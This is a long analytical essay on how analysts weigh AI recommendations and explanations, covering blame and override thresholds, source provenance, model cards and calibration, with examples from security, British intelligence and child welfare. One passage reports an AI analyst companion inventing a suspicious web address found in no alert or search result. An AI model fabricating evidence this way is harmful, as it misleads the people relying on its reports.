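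Analysts rarely asked for explanations. Across 108 tickets, the researchers recorded one request for an explanation, compared with six demands for raw evidence and five requests for a different format or length. Before adoption took off, one analyst had said they would need to see how the companion reached its conclusions to trust it more. The interface showed every reasoning step and search as it happened, which may have given analysts what they needed, but the researchers didn't report how often anyone read the steps.

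Analysts also customized the companion by editing its standing instructions, which included the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. The median overlap between draft and final report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original ones. Analysts chose which instructions to use and some edited more than others, so the difference may partly reflect who was working and when.

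Time savings are harder to establish. One analyst had estimated that a ticket took 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and closed tickets with the companion in a median of 9.9 minutes. A second had estimated 15 minutes and took 7.6. The third had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and took 20.6. The researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates, and nobody timed the same kinds of ticket without the companion.

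Banstola and colleagues cite two other studies of language models in security work with similar findings. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months and found that the analysts mostly used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing, while making decisions themselves. Kramer and colleagues tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and found that summaries written without human help often left out critical details or introduced errors.

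The analysts used the companion heavily, but this doesn't establish that they relied on it appropriately. Over-reliance and under-reliance can't be calculated because the analysts didn't record a verdict before seeing the companion's draft, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The researchers, who had built the tool themselves, are reassured by the analysts' edits and by one incident in which the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from, which shows only that one analyst was alert on one occasion. In 35 tickets the analysts filed the companion's text word for word, and the records don't show whether they had checked it first.

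## Accountability and what an analyst must be able to defend

An analyst who files a report answers for it, even if software drafted most of the text. Suppose the malware classifier correctly flags a file as malicious, and the analyst shuts down a payment server to contain it. The next morning her manager asks what she saw, what else the file could have been and how sure she was. She can't answer any of these questions by citing the classifier's score of 0.91. Although the recommendation was right, it was not enough to act on by itself, because she needed reasons for the shutdown before anyone knew whether the file was malicious.

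A court or an inquiry may ask the same questions years later, when the outcome is known. British intelligence analysts work under written standards that should prepare them for this, and those standards resulted from an inquiry.

### The Butler review and the analytic standards

Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction found that several key judgements in the government's pre-war assessments did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence, according to *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Butler wanted assessments to draw on a wide range of information, make clear how reliable the sources were, and separate confirmed fact from interpretation and speculation. He also wanted analysts to challenge one another.

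The government responded by creating a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose Common Analytical Standards now apply across the British assessment community. These require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. The most important requirement here is that analysis be auditable, which in practice means that another person can retrace the reasoning from the sources to the judgement and see where it was weak.

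Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and considered how AI affects each standard. A model's output may blend sources of very different reliability, and one model may feed another, so an analyst can struggle to say what a conclusion rests on. That makes the work less auditable and less objective. A tool tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material, which isn't rigorous. An analyst who thinks the system is infallible may stop challenging it and lose her independence. If she checks its output by hand, the work may no longer be timely.

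Refusing to use AI can also conflict with the standards. Hughes and colleagues argue that an analyst who ignores a useful tool may miss patterns that only a machine could find in so much data, and so fail to be comprehensive. She can therefore be criticised for ignoring the tool as well as for following it, and she cannot blame the software in either case. The organisation that produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the error rates of its AI methods, and its analysts must account for the methods' limitations in their conclusions.

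*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, gives some idea of how analysts meet such demands. The researchers interviewed six experienced analysts in British defence intelligence, who worked on subjects such as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each described one memorable task from start to finish and later checked the researchers' diagram of it. Four of the six described recording the judgements and caveats behind a claim and keeping a trail back to the source reports. Four described having to argue for a hypothesis so that colleagues could test it.

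A system that delivers only a result gives the analyst little basis for challenging it. As Hepenstal and colleagues point out, she can't tell which lines of inquiry the system has explored or which remain open. They also describe a harm that develops over time. A tool that extracts names from reports into a database saves analysts a lot of reading, but analysts learn what normal activity looks like by reading reports, and without that knowledge they are worse at noticing what is odd or missing. The researchers inferred this from how six people described their work and did not test any AI tool on them, but the inference is plausible.

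A feature attribution would not supply the missing trail. SHAP attributes a model's output to properties of the file, such as its entropy, whereas an intelligence analyst's trail leads to a source whose access and motives she can assess. Hughes and colleagues draw a more useful requirement for language models from one of their government interviews, which is that the model must cite its sources accurately so that an analyst can verify the information.

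### Relevant causes

In a 2021 report for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a University of Birmingham team tried to describe what a good explanation would contain. The team treated explanation as a process in which two parties come to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The parties can agree at three levels. A "cluster" is a group of features that usually occur together, a "belief" is a reason they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to an action.

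In the malware alert, the cluster is high entropy, memory-writing functions and a missing signature. The belief is that these features occur together because somebody packed the file to hide code that attacks other programs, and the policy is to isolate the laptop before the code spreads. An attribution gives the analyst only the cluster, so she has to supply the belief and the policy herself. When the file is the company's own installer, the cluster is present but the belief is false, because the developer compressed the file to save space. A manager who challenged the decision to isolate the laptop would challenge that belief.

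The report's first guideline is that explanations should include relevant causes, meaning plausible causes that directly affect the event or account for most of it. If a person caused the event, the explanation should treat the cause as deliberate. The other guidelines are that explanations should include the features relevant to both parties' goals, suit the audience, involve the listener, and help with future action where necessary. These are proposals drawn from a framework, and the report's summary gives no evidence that following them improves decisions. They do fit the stated wish of the security analysts in the last section to know what had happened and what to do next.

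Chris Baber, a Birmingham professor who led the work, phrases the analyst's question to the machine as "why are you telling me that?" He thinks a good answer compares the possible responses and their consequences, rather than only explaining how the algorithm produced its output. For an analyst, those consequences include what will happen to her if she is wrong.

### How blame lowers the bar for agreement

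The effect of blame can be worked out exactly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation do not cost the same. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 9, and let p be the analyst's probability that a file is malicious once she has taken everything into account, including the recommendation and its explanation. If she escalates, she expects to pay 1 × (1 − p). If she closes the alert, she expects to pay 9 × p. She should therefore escalate when

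9p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add one assumption to this standard calculation. A mistake costs the decision-maker more if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose the classifier recommends escalation, the analyst closes the alert anyway, and the file turns out to be malicious. There will be an audit, and somebody will ask why she ignored the warning. If this costs her another 10, she will escalate when

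(9 + 10)p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 0.05

Only the analyst bears the extra 10. The organisation loses 9 from a miss whatever the classifier recommended. Suppose the classifier recommends escalating a file. The analyst phones the laptop's owner, who remembers building an installer that morning but isn't certain it was this one, and the analyst puts the probability that the file is malicious at 7%. Across 100 such files, the organisation would lose 7 × 9 = 63 if she closed every alert and 93 if she escalated every one, so it would be better off if she closed them. But she would lose 7 × 19 = 133 by closing them, so she escalates.

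| Extra cost of a miss after overriding "escalate" | She escalates above | Her decision on the 7% file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Close |
| 2 | 8.3% | Close |
| 10 | 5% | Escalate |
| 90 | 1% | Escalate |
| 990 | 0.1% | Escalate |

An explanation can change only the analyst's estimate p, while blame changes the threshold p must cross before she overrides the recommendation. If that threshold is above 93%, an explanation could convince her that a file is 93% likely to be harmless and she would still follow the recommendation to escalate it. As the penalty grows, she overrides only when she is practically certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that decision-makers follow recommendations at least as often when the penalty for deviating rises, and that an unlimited penalty eliminates mistakes caused by deviating from the algorithm.

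Anyone who measures how often analysts agree with a system should therefore be careful about crediting its explanations for the agreement. If two security teams had the same classifier and explanations and equally good analysts, the team with the harsher manager could still agree with the system more often. Most experiments in this field can't measure this effect because their participants have no manager.

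Blame can also make analysts miss attacks. Suppose the classifier recommends closing an alert, and a needless escalation earns the analyst a reprimand equivalent to a loss of 1, on top of the ordinary loss of 1. Her threshold for escalating then rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. She will close a file that has a 15% chance of being malicious, at an expected loss to the organisation of 1.35, when the expected loss from escalating it would have been 0.85.

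These thresholds also show that no single confidence level is right for accepting every recommendation. Baber reports that, in his team's model of human decision-making, a person with no other source should accept an AI recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94%. That may be right for the decision they modelled. But if missing malware is nine times as bad as escalating a clean file, and there is no blame, an analyst who has only the classifier to go on should accept "escalate" when its probability of malware is above 10%, and "close" only when its probability that the file is clean is at least 90%.

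### How much harm the penalty does

Agreeing too readily with recommendations isn't necessarily disastrous. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate their model with a decision-maker and an algorithm that each see one number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the cautious action, here escalation, when its number is above a half. With the costs used above, the organisation's losses per 100 files are as follows.

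| Situation | Expected cost per 100 files |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone, no recommendation | 45.0 |
| With recommendation, no extra penalty | 22.5 |
| With recommendation, extra penalty of 10 | 22.8 |
| With recommendation, unlimited penalty | 23.75 |

The recommendation halves the cost, and even unlimited blame removes very little of that gain, because the algorithm's clue is very informative in this example and few files fall between the two thresholds. The penalty matters more when noisy evidence leaves both the analyst's judgment and the algorithm's recommendation uncertain. In the extreme case, an algorithm that recommends escalation at random gives her no information about the file but still exposes her to the penalty, so she escalates files that she would rightly have closed. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings decisions are worse with any recommendation than with none.

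They propose two remedies. The algorithm could less often make the recommendation that people are afraid to override, or it could make no recommendation on uncertain cases, which leaves the analyst with nothing to override. Both would help in the model, but a designer has to know how much people fear deviating, which is hard to measure.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the penalty in any real workplace. It cites Albright's study of bail decisions in American courts, which isolated the effect of recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. A similar study of analysts would provide stronger evidence than interviews with security staff do.

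### Extra reading and defensible overrides

Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 threat intelligence analysts, detection engineers and chief security officers. ("Infobesity" means information overload.) They found that AI tools gave staff fewer raw events to process but added "explanation load", the work of reading and verifying the confidence scores, highlighted features and records of origin that came with each recommendation. Staff alternated between deferring to the tools and doubting them. Teams developed set routines for settling disagreements with the tools, and when staff overrode a recommendation, they considered how the override would look under scrutiny.

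University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes these routines in more detail, including second opinions, approval by two people, and formal documentation when somebody overrides a recommendation. Staff consider both whether the system is correct and whether a decision would hold up under questions from regulators, lawyers or auditors. The article reports 32 interviews, but by its own account AI wrote it and university staff edited it, so it is a weak source for anything beyond the general picture.

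A documentation rule can have as much effect as blame, and a small adjustment to the earlier calculation shows how. Suppose that overriding an "escalate" recommendation requires a written justification and a colleague's signature, and that this is as much trouble as half a false alarm. The analyst pays this cost whether or not she turns out to be right, so closing the alert now costs her 9p + 0.5. She escalates when

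9p + 0.5 > 1 − p, or p > (1 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.05

This is the same threshold that the penalty of 10 produced. If the paperwork is more trouble than a false alarm, she always escalates, even when she is certain the file is harmless, and no explanation could change that. The rule may still be worth having, since it gives people a reason to think before they dismiss a warning, but it discourages correct overrides as much as incorrect ones. An organisation could avoid this by requiring the same justification for following a recommendation as for rejecting it.

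Singh and Mulgund offer reasonable evidence that security staff think about how they will defend an override. They don't show that this concern makes staff agree with the system more often. A nervous analyst might reject a recommendation that she can't explain to an auditor, in which case accountability would lead to under-reliance. Twelve interviews can establish that a motive exists, but measuring its effect would require a study like Albright's.

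The complaint about extra work is more credible because it also appears elsewhere. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey by ISC2, a professional association for security staff, in which 65% said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations. In the same survey, 89% said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. People who have seen such errors have good reason to check. The survey asked about recommendations in general, so explanations may account for only part of the extra time.

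*From Evidence to Decisions*, a study based on interviews with 15 cybersecurity practitioners, notes that established doctrine sets out technical procedures for handling incidents but offers little guidance on producing and communicating the reports that others will use to make decisions.

### Who feels responsible

An explanation might also change how responsible a person feels, as distinct from how much other people blame them. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 online participants, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The classifier was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data so that it was right only half the time. Participants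 received no feedback on their answers.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived transparency was related to "negative consultations", in which a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

| Path from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Coefficient |
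|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people with equal trust and sense of responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with following more wrong advice. These two indirect associations outweighed the direct one, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice. Perceived transparency had an almost identical total association with switching from a wrong answer to a right one (+0.174), so it was associated with more switching in both directions.

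The result can be easy to overstate because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not perceived transparency. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but the correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. The correlations with trust (0.097) and assigned responsibility (0.100) were no stronger. A person inclined to like the AI might rate it as transparent, competent and responsible, and follow it more, without any of these attitudes causing another.

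The measure of responsibility is ambiguous too. Participants were asked whether they agreed that the outcome was "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Someone could agree because the AI had helped, without feeling any less answerable for the decision. Participants also had no one to answer to. An analyst whose name is on the report may find the AI just as transparent and still feel fully responsible for the decision.

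There is some reason to expect this. Matschak and colleagues cite Lerner and Tetlock's review of earlier research, in which people who expected to justify their judgements processed information more carefully and were less prone to bias. This finding and the threshold calculation, in which accountability leads to worse decisions, can both be true because they concern accountability for different things. An analyst who expects to be asked what she checked has a reason to check. If she expects to be asked only why she went against the system, her safest course is to follow it.

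Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, and requiring them to justify changing their minds to agree with the AI. They tested neither suggestion, but the second would make users document their reasons for agreeing with the AI, which they usually don't have to do.

### Preferring not to know

Explanations can also expose something that the decision-maker would have to defend. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000, with help from an AI that predicted default risk. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. This is the kind of change in decisions that advocates of transparency have in mind.

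But participants could often choose whether to see the explanation. In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the reasons for it. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid were more likely than others to choose to see the prediction, but also more likely to avoid the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points. It almost vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so a general dislike of reading can't explain it.

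A person who never opened the explanation can truthfully say she didn't know the system was discriminating. Opening it would have forced her to choose between her bonus and a decision she could defend. The Sandia analysts in the last section also left most explanations closed, but they had no obvious reason to avoid them. Chan's participants were not lenders, and a real loan officer faces regulators who might not accept ignorance as an excuse. She also has more than a small bonus at stake, which could make her more tempted to leave the explanation closed.

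### A reason that someone can check

Explanations might still seem to be the remedy for all this. If the analyst has to give reasons, a system that supplies reasons should help her to do so. Whether it does depends on what a reviewer could do with the text. Imagine two entries in the record for the company's installer:

- "Escalated. The file appears to be packed and to inject code into another process, which is typical of malware loaders."
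- "Closed. The file's fingerprint matches an entry made in the build log at 9:14 today, and the developer confirmed it by phone. I did not check whether somebody had tampered with the build server."

Although the first entry reads well and its statements about the file may all be true, it doesn't help a reviewer distinguish this installer from real malware with the same features. A language model could have written it for either. The second entry contains a claim that could have turned out false and that the reviewer can check without the classifier. It also includes a doubt, as Butler would have wanted. The screenshots that the university security team kept in its reports allow the same kind of check.

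Bayes' rule quantifies the difference. Suppose the analyst has seen the score and thinks the file is 30% likely to be malicious, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. To update on new evidence, she multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing it if the file is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the file is clean. If the system was equally likely to produce the rationale in both cases, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30%. Suppose instead that she finds a matching entry in the build log, which exists for 99% of genuine installers and for 2% of malicious files, because an attacker has broken into the build server. The odds become 0.43 × 0.02/0.99, or about 0.009, and the probability falls to about 0.9%. That is low enough for her to close the alert even if a miss after an override carried a further penalty of 90.

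An explanation can help her reach that evidence. If it says "No digital signature", she might ask who built the file, and the answer would lead her to the log. Chan's second experiment tested this use of explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they would know that the label was mistaken. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Evidently, people can fail to connect an explanation with the knowledge that makes it useful,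 even when both are available to them.

How reviewers treat the record then affects the analyst's decisions. If they excuse a miss when the entry shows sensible checks and an honest statement of doubt, the extra penalty for overriding the system might fall from 10 to 2, and she could close the 7% file that she previously escalated. If instead they excuse a miss whenever the system recommended closing the alert and gave a plausible reason, agreeing with the system protects her. If that protection cut her share of the penalty for a miss from 9 to 4, her threshold would rise from 10% to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. She would then close a file with a 15% chance of being malicious, and the record would include the system's well-written explanation for closing it.

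## The data provenance and system limits that recommendations leave out

A reviewer can check the note about the build log because it includes a source, a time and a person to call. Recommendations rarely come with any of these. The analyst sees three features and their contributions beside "malicious, 0.91", but she can't use them to answer most of the questions she would ask about a human source. The answers below are invented, but any of them could change what she does about the company's installer.

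| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which sources fed the score? | The file's contents only, with no build records |
| How old and how reliable are they? | The scanner misreads one compressed file in 20 |
| Does a second alert rest on the same source? | Yes, the mail filter uses the same vendor's classifier |
| What did the developers train the system on? | Files from 2018 to 2024, half of them malicious |
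| Where does it fail? | Nobody has tested it on software written in-house |
| How sure is it about this file? | 0.91 describes files in general, and in-house installers are unusual files |

Somebody has to record these answers separately from the explanation and put them where the analyst can find them.

### Two alerts from one report

The question about shared sources is the easiest to overlook, because two alerts look like corroboration. Suppose a security company publishes a report in March that lists an internet address as a criminal group's control server. A firewall vendor copies the address into its blocklist, and a threat-intelligence service uses the same report to give the address a risk score of 88 out of 100. In June the criminals abandon the address, and a supplier of ordinary software components rents it. In September a developer at the analyst's company downloads a component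 from it, and the analyst receives two alerts, both based on the March report. The firewall reports contact with a known control server, and the intelligence service reports traffic to a high-risk address.

The two alerts come from different companies and use different words. Their explanations would probably list different features too, such as "address on blocklist" and "poor reputation". Yet both alerts depend on the same outdated line in one report.

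Bayes' rule shows how much an analyst who misses this could overestimate the risk. Suppose that before any alert she puts the chance that the laptop is compromised at 5%, and that each alert appears for 80% of compromised laptops and 4% of clean ones. The first alert multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.04, or 20, which raises the probability to 51%. A second alert based on separate evidence would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise it to 95%. But this second alert was bound to follow the first whether or not the laptop was compromised, so it leaves the odds unchanged and her estimate should stay at 51%.

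Sources can also overlap partly. If half of the firewall's false alarms come from errors in the shared report and the rest from causes unique to the firewall, the second alert follows the first on 52% of clean laptops (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 4%). Even if it follows the first on 80% of compromised laptops, it multiplies the odds of compromise by only 0.80/0.52, or about 1.5.

| What the analyst has | Probability that the laptop is compromised |
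|---|---|
| One alert | 51% |
| Two alerts from the same report | 51% |
| Two alerts that share half their false alarms | 62% |
| Two alerts from separate evidence | 95% |

At 51% she should investigate, while at 95% she might disconnect the laptop and tell the company's customers about a breach. Even 51% is too high given that the address changed owners in June, but she can find that out only if the alert shows when somebody last checked the listing.

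### Tracing a decision back to its sources

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose a way to make such links visible. They define decision provenance as information about the data flows that lead to a decision or action, and about its effects. They compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain, which lets a manufacturer trace a faulty part to its source. It would apply to the two alerts roughly as follows.

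1. Each system records what data it receives, from whom and when, and what it does with the data. Developers can write this logging into an application, which captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the operating system can watch data move between programs, which misses less but produces enormous records.
2. The systems describe these events in a common format. One candidate is PROV, a web standard that can represent which party did what with which data.
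3. The organisations involved join their records, or at least let others query them. Otherwise the trail ends at the firewall vendor's door.
4. The analyst traces each alert backwards. Both trails lead to the March report, so she counts them as one piece of evidence.
5. Once she knows that the listing is stale, she or the vendor traces it forwards to find every other alert and blocked connection that depended on it.
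6. Software can also use the records before anyone looks at them, for example by discarding data past an expiry date or refusing input that has passed through an unreliable organisation.

The third step is the hardest. Singh and colleagues point out that the records may be sensitive, that organisations may use incompatible systems, and that a company has mixed motives for keeping evidence that might either show it was at fault or clear it. Somebody therefore has to guarantee that nobody has altered the records. For intelligence agencies, a full trail could also identify a secret source. They might prevent this by giving each source a code, so that an analyst could see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it was.

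A complete trail would show the analyst whom to ask about the March report, but not whether the report was right when it appeared. She would also need the trail in a readable form, and Singh and colleagues concede that provenance records quickly become too complex for most people. An auditor may want the whole chain, while someone with a queue of alerts may need only a line reading "both alerts derive from one report, last checked in March". Singh and colleagues were making a proposal and tested none of this on users.

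### What a model card records

A model card is a standard record of a system as a whole. Hughes and colleagues, in their study for British intelligence, describe model cards as covering a system's training data, intended use and potential limitations. Datasheets are similar records for datasets, and they state why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they processed it, and who maintains it.

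The documentation listed for the malware classifier in the first section is a short model card. For the installer, its most important entry is that nobody tested the classifier on software written in-house. The false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 clean files came from a test collection without any such software, so the analyst can't use it to estimate how often the classifier wrongly flags her colleagues' work, which could be one file in 1,000 or one in three.

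The analyst has to realise for herself that the file belongs to the untested group, and the alert screen may not show that it was built in-house. A better design would combine the card with the case record, so that a warning appeared whenever a file came from one of the company's own build servers. Singh and colleagues suggest something similar for automated systems, where software could stop the model from processing incoming data if the records showed that it came from a recognisably different source than the training data.

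A card also depends on its writers knowing where the system fails. They can report which groups they tested and which they skipped, but they can't report a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Sixteen officials and a fictitious classifier

People who receive AI-assisted intelligence do ask for some of this information. Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, held interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Sixteen senior officials from several departments and agencies considered an election security scenario and received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier. The classifier and its outputs were fictitious.

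The officials scrutinised this intelligence much more than they usually scrutinise other sources. They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. This is reasonable because someone can often confirm an event by looking, whereas establishing a cause requires ruling out other explanations. They considered the AI's output useful for starting an investigation and deciding what to collect next, but insufficient by itself for high-stakes action.

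All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models they couldn't interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other intelligence, open or secret. The two alerts show that a second source is useful only if it doesn't depend on the same data as the first. An official who reads a finished assessment can't check that herself, so a request for corroboration has to ask whether the sources are independent.

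Technical detail can reassure some readers but discourage others from joining the discussion. Only a minority of participants asked for it, such as how the system had performed before and how its developers had trained and evaluated it. These participants then dominated the conversation. Others dropped out of parts of it, and one said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision at all.

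Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach. The main assessment would stay readable for everyone, and an annex with the system's performance and limitations would be available on request. They also want short expert briefings before important decisions, and formal accreditation for AI systems. Behind the readable layer, they propose reducing the technical information in stages:

| Stage | Information about the model |
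|---|---|
| Analyst receives | Error rates at different thresholds, origin of the training data, source of the model |
| Analyst summarises as | Accuracy and historic consistency |
| Analyst combines these into | One rating of statistical confidence |
| Official reads | Standard terms for probability and analytical confidence |

A single rating suits busy readers, but it could leave out the facts that matter most. Two assessments might both be rated highly even though both rely on the March report, and no rating based only on accuracy and consistency would show this. The rating would need at least a note of which sources the assessments share.

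Details about a tool could also lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources, a risk the researchers identified from one interview. The exercise couldn't test this, because every official took part in the same session and no comparison group received less information. The exercise is good evidence of what 16 officials wanted when they knew researchers were watching, but it doesn't establish that getting it would have improved their decisions.

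### Knowing the family but not the score

Child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked with this kind of gap every day. The county's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year alleging mistreatment of children, and the workers decide which to investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county introduced a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data, including criminal history and previous contact with child welfare, into one risk score. The county meant the score to help workers when a call left the risk unclear, and its guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

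A risk score alone doesn't show which outcome it predicts. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the county's model estimates the probability that an investigation will end with the child's placement outside the home, which isn't the probability that somebody is hurting the child. Placement also depends on what officials decide, so a family could score high partly because officials have tended to remove children from families like it. A worker who reads the score as "chance of abuse" will misjudge it even if the model predicts placements perfectly, but one sentence on a model card would correct that misreading.

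*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied workers who had received little information about how their risk score worked and knew things about a case that the score left out. These two gaps make each other worse. For example, a caller may tell a worker that the father moved out last month. Unless she knows that the model uses only administrative records, she can't tell whether the score already includes his departure or she needs to adjust for it, so she may count it twice or not at all.

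GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which summarizes related work by many of the same researchers, quotes a worker who objected to the age of the data because she thought a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on a family's situation today. The researchers credit workers with reducing the racial disparities that the algorithm would have produced, but she might still be wrong about the prison term, since old convictions could help predict placement on average. Showing her the date would let her raise the objection, but settling it would take evidence about outcomes.

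*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, found that practitioners distrusted algorithms whose outputs missed important context. The issue came up in 14 interviews (70%) and in 30 of the consultations about children's permanent placement (75%). The study also noted that much of the information used in the decisions came from the caseworker's own perception of the family. As with the two alerts, a caseworker whose impression feeds an algorithm may take a matching output as confirmation from a second source.

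A score without context can still be useful. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compared an algorithmic tool's scores with state hospital records its developers never had. In the control group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kind that mistreatment can cause, and the pattern was consistent across the main racial, gender and socioeconomic groups. Access to the tool also improved children's outcomes by changing which reports workers chose to investigate. The researchers never heard of an investigator consulting the score when visiting a family, and found no marked change in how investigators behaved.

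This is stronger evidence than interviews about distrust because it measures what happened to children. But it concerns access to the tool, so it can't show how much more workers might have gained from knowing the tool's limits. The hospital comparison also belongs on a model card. Workers would learn from it that the score carries information about harm itself, which a test against placement records alone could not establish.

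### What 91% refers to

The last question in the opening table was how sure the system is about this file. A well-calibrated score of 0.91 means that 91% of all files with that score are malicious, but the rate can differ for a particular kind of file. Suppose 1,000 past files scored 0.91 and 910 of them were malicious. If 50 of the 1,000 were in-house software and only two of those were malicious, the rate is 4% for in-house software and about 96% (908/950) for the rest. The score is therefore badly misleading about the installer, which is in-house software, even though it is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 files. Given the costs in the last section, the analyst should close an alert at 4%, since she escalates only above 10%.

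Scores are often miscalibrated for the whole group as well. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. When such a model gives a 90% chance of rain, it might rain only 70% of the time. A change in the mix of cases has a similar effect. If half of the classifier's training files were malicious, a score of 0.91 meant odds of about 10 to 1 that a training file was malicious. On the company's network, perhaps one file in 100 is malicious, which makes the odds 99 times lower. If malware and clean software look the same in both places, a file on the network that scores 0.91 has about a 9% chance of being malicious. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Vela and colleagues in which models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data.

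Engineers usually summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |m_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of files in bin b, n is the total number of files, m_b is the share of the bin's files that are malicious, and s_b is the average score of all files in the bin. Suppose 900 files score 0.02 and 18 of them (2%) are malicious, while another 100 files score 0.91 and 70 of them are malicious. Then ECE = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.021. A documentation page could truthfully report an average error of 2.1 percentage points, even though the error is 21 points for the files that reach an analyst.

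### What people did with confidence figures

Correcting a miscalibrated score is fairly easy. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which remaps scores to match how often past predictions came true, without ever giving a higher raw score a lower probability. In a model that forecast rain, it cut expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. Accuracy barely moved, from 79.5% to 79.7%, because the correction changes the model's confidence scores but rarely its answers.

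They then tested whether people acted differently. In the rain experiment, 150 online participants each saw 20 forecasts, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and learned whether it had rained. In a second experiment, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could change their rating. Small bonuses and penalties depended on whether the borrower repaid. Different groups saw different versions of the model's probabilities.

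Calibration alone barely changed how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed it. This isn't very surprising, since participants had no way of knowing that one model was better calibrated, because twenty cases are too few to notice that forecasts of 90% come true 80% of the time.

One version did change behaviour. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

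w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers took γ = 0.71 from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, a displayed 91% feels like about 80%, so they corrected for the distortion by displaying a true 80% as roughly 91%. In both experiments, participants' decisions correlated more strongly with the model's predictions when they saw these adjusted numbers than when they saw the calibrated ones. Their stated trust didn't change, so a questionnaire would again have missed the change in reliance.

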